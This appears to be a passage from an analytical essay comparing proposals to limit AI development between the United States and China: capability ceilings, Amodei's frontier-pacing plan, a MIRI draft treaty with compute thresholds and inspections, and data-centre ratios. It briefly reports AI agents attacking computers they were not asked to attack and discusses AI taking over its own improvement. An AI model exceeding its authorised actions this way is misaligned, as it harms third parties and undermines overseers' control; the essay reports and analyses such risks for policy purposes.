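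If the United States and China both stopped at the same level of model capability, one that people could safely monitor, the limit might keep both countries' AI under control without giving China parity. The United States could still use its lead in chips to run about five times as many copies of its models.

The two kinds of limit also differ in how much cheating they can withstand. A government that broke a control limit would endanger itself as well as its rival, which gives it a reason to comply that no admiral had. But a single breach could cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence even once. They have no sufficiency point to provide slack, so they create some by setting the ceiling well below the level they fear. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a hundredfold margin in training computation would last just over four years.

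### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing AI down without fixing a ceiling (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

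In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thinks a pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best proprietary ones in early December, so the delay could be a real sacrifice if it carried through to the release of Anthropic's model.

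Amodei wants the same rules for all American companies, but he does not offer China equal terms. He wants safety talks with Beijing while the United States keeps its export controls. He also hopes that slowing down could gain a year or two for safety research without giving up the American lead, but that lead is only a few months. American companies could not slow down by a year on their own and stay ahead, so the plan needs either export controls that work much better than they have so far or cooperation from China, which has little reason to help preserve a lead it is trying to close.

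The evaluators are the best part of the plan, because someone who works inside a company every day could notice preparations for a forbidden training run. But the plan puts no evaluators inside Chinese companies or secret government laboratories, and Amodei acknowledges that verifying an agreement with authoritarian governments would be difficult. His proposal is therefore much stronger as a way to control American companies than as a limit between rival states.

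### A treaty with equal vetoes

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California go much further. Their draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, slightly less than some leading models used in 2025. Runs of more than 10^22 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A separate limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. Countries would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities.

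The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers.

The United States and China would be formally equal, each with a veto and the same ceilings. Scher and colleagues admit that Washington would give up its technological lead. That might make the terms more attractive to Beijing, although American companies would keep more chips for running existing models. Other countries would start without a veto, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave most states fewer rights than the nuclear powers. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt.

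Cheating on a small scale would be slow. A run of 10^22 operations takes 16 H100 chips about a week, so the same chips would need nearly two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Inspectors would use satellites, records of electricity use, surprise visits and informants to look for larger secret clusters. They would also interview researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills.

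Open cheating would be much faster. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 of these chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in under three hours and one of 10^26 in about 11 days. If a government expelled the inspectors, its rivals would know at once but would have only days to respond. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle their chips and factories, which might make a breakout take a decade or more. They instead proposed keeping the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

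They also wanted a halt before any AI could do a substantial part of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI has reached that point or is close to it.

### A ratio for chips

Data centres are the nearest thing in AI to battleships, since they are expensive, visible and slow to build. A limit on their total computing power would leave most research unrestricted and give rivals more warning than a limit on training runs. Models could still improve, so the limit would do more to balance power between states than to keep AI under control.

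The two countries would struggle to agree on a ratio. A freeze would preserve an American advantage of about five to one, which is far more lopsided than the ratio Japan rejected in the 1930s. Equal ceilings at China's current level would require the United States to scrap four-fifths of its computing power. If the ceilings were set at the American level, China could grow fivefold before the limit affected it. A compromise of 5:3 would let China triple its total while American companies added nothing. Japan got a promise about Pacific fortifications in return for accepting less than parity. The United States could perhaps offer China access to better chips in exchange for a permanent ceiling, but it would first have to decide that a smaller lead was safe.
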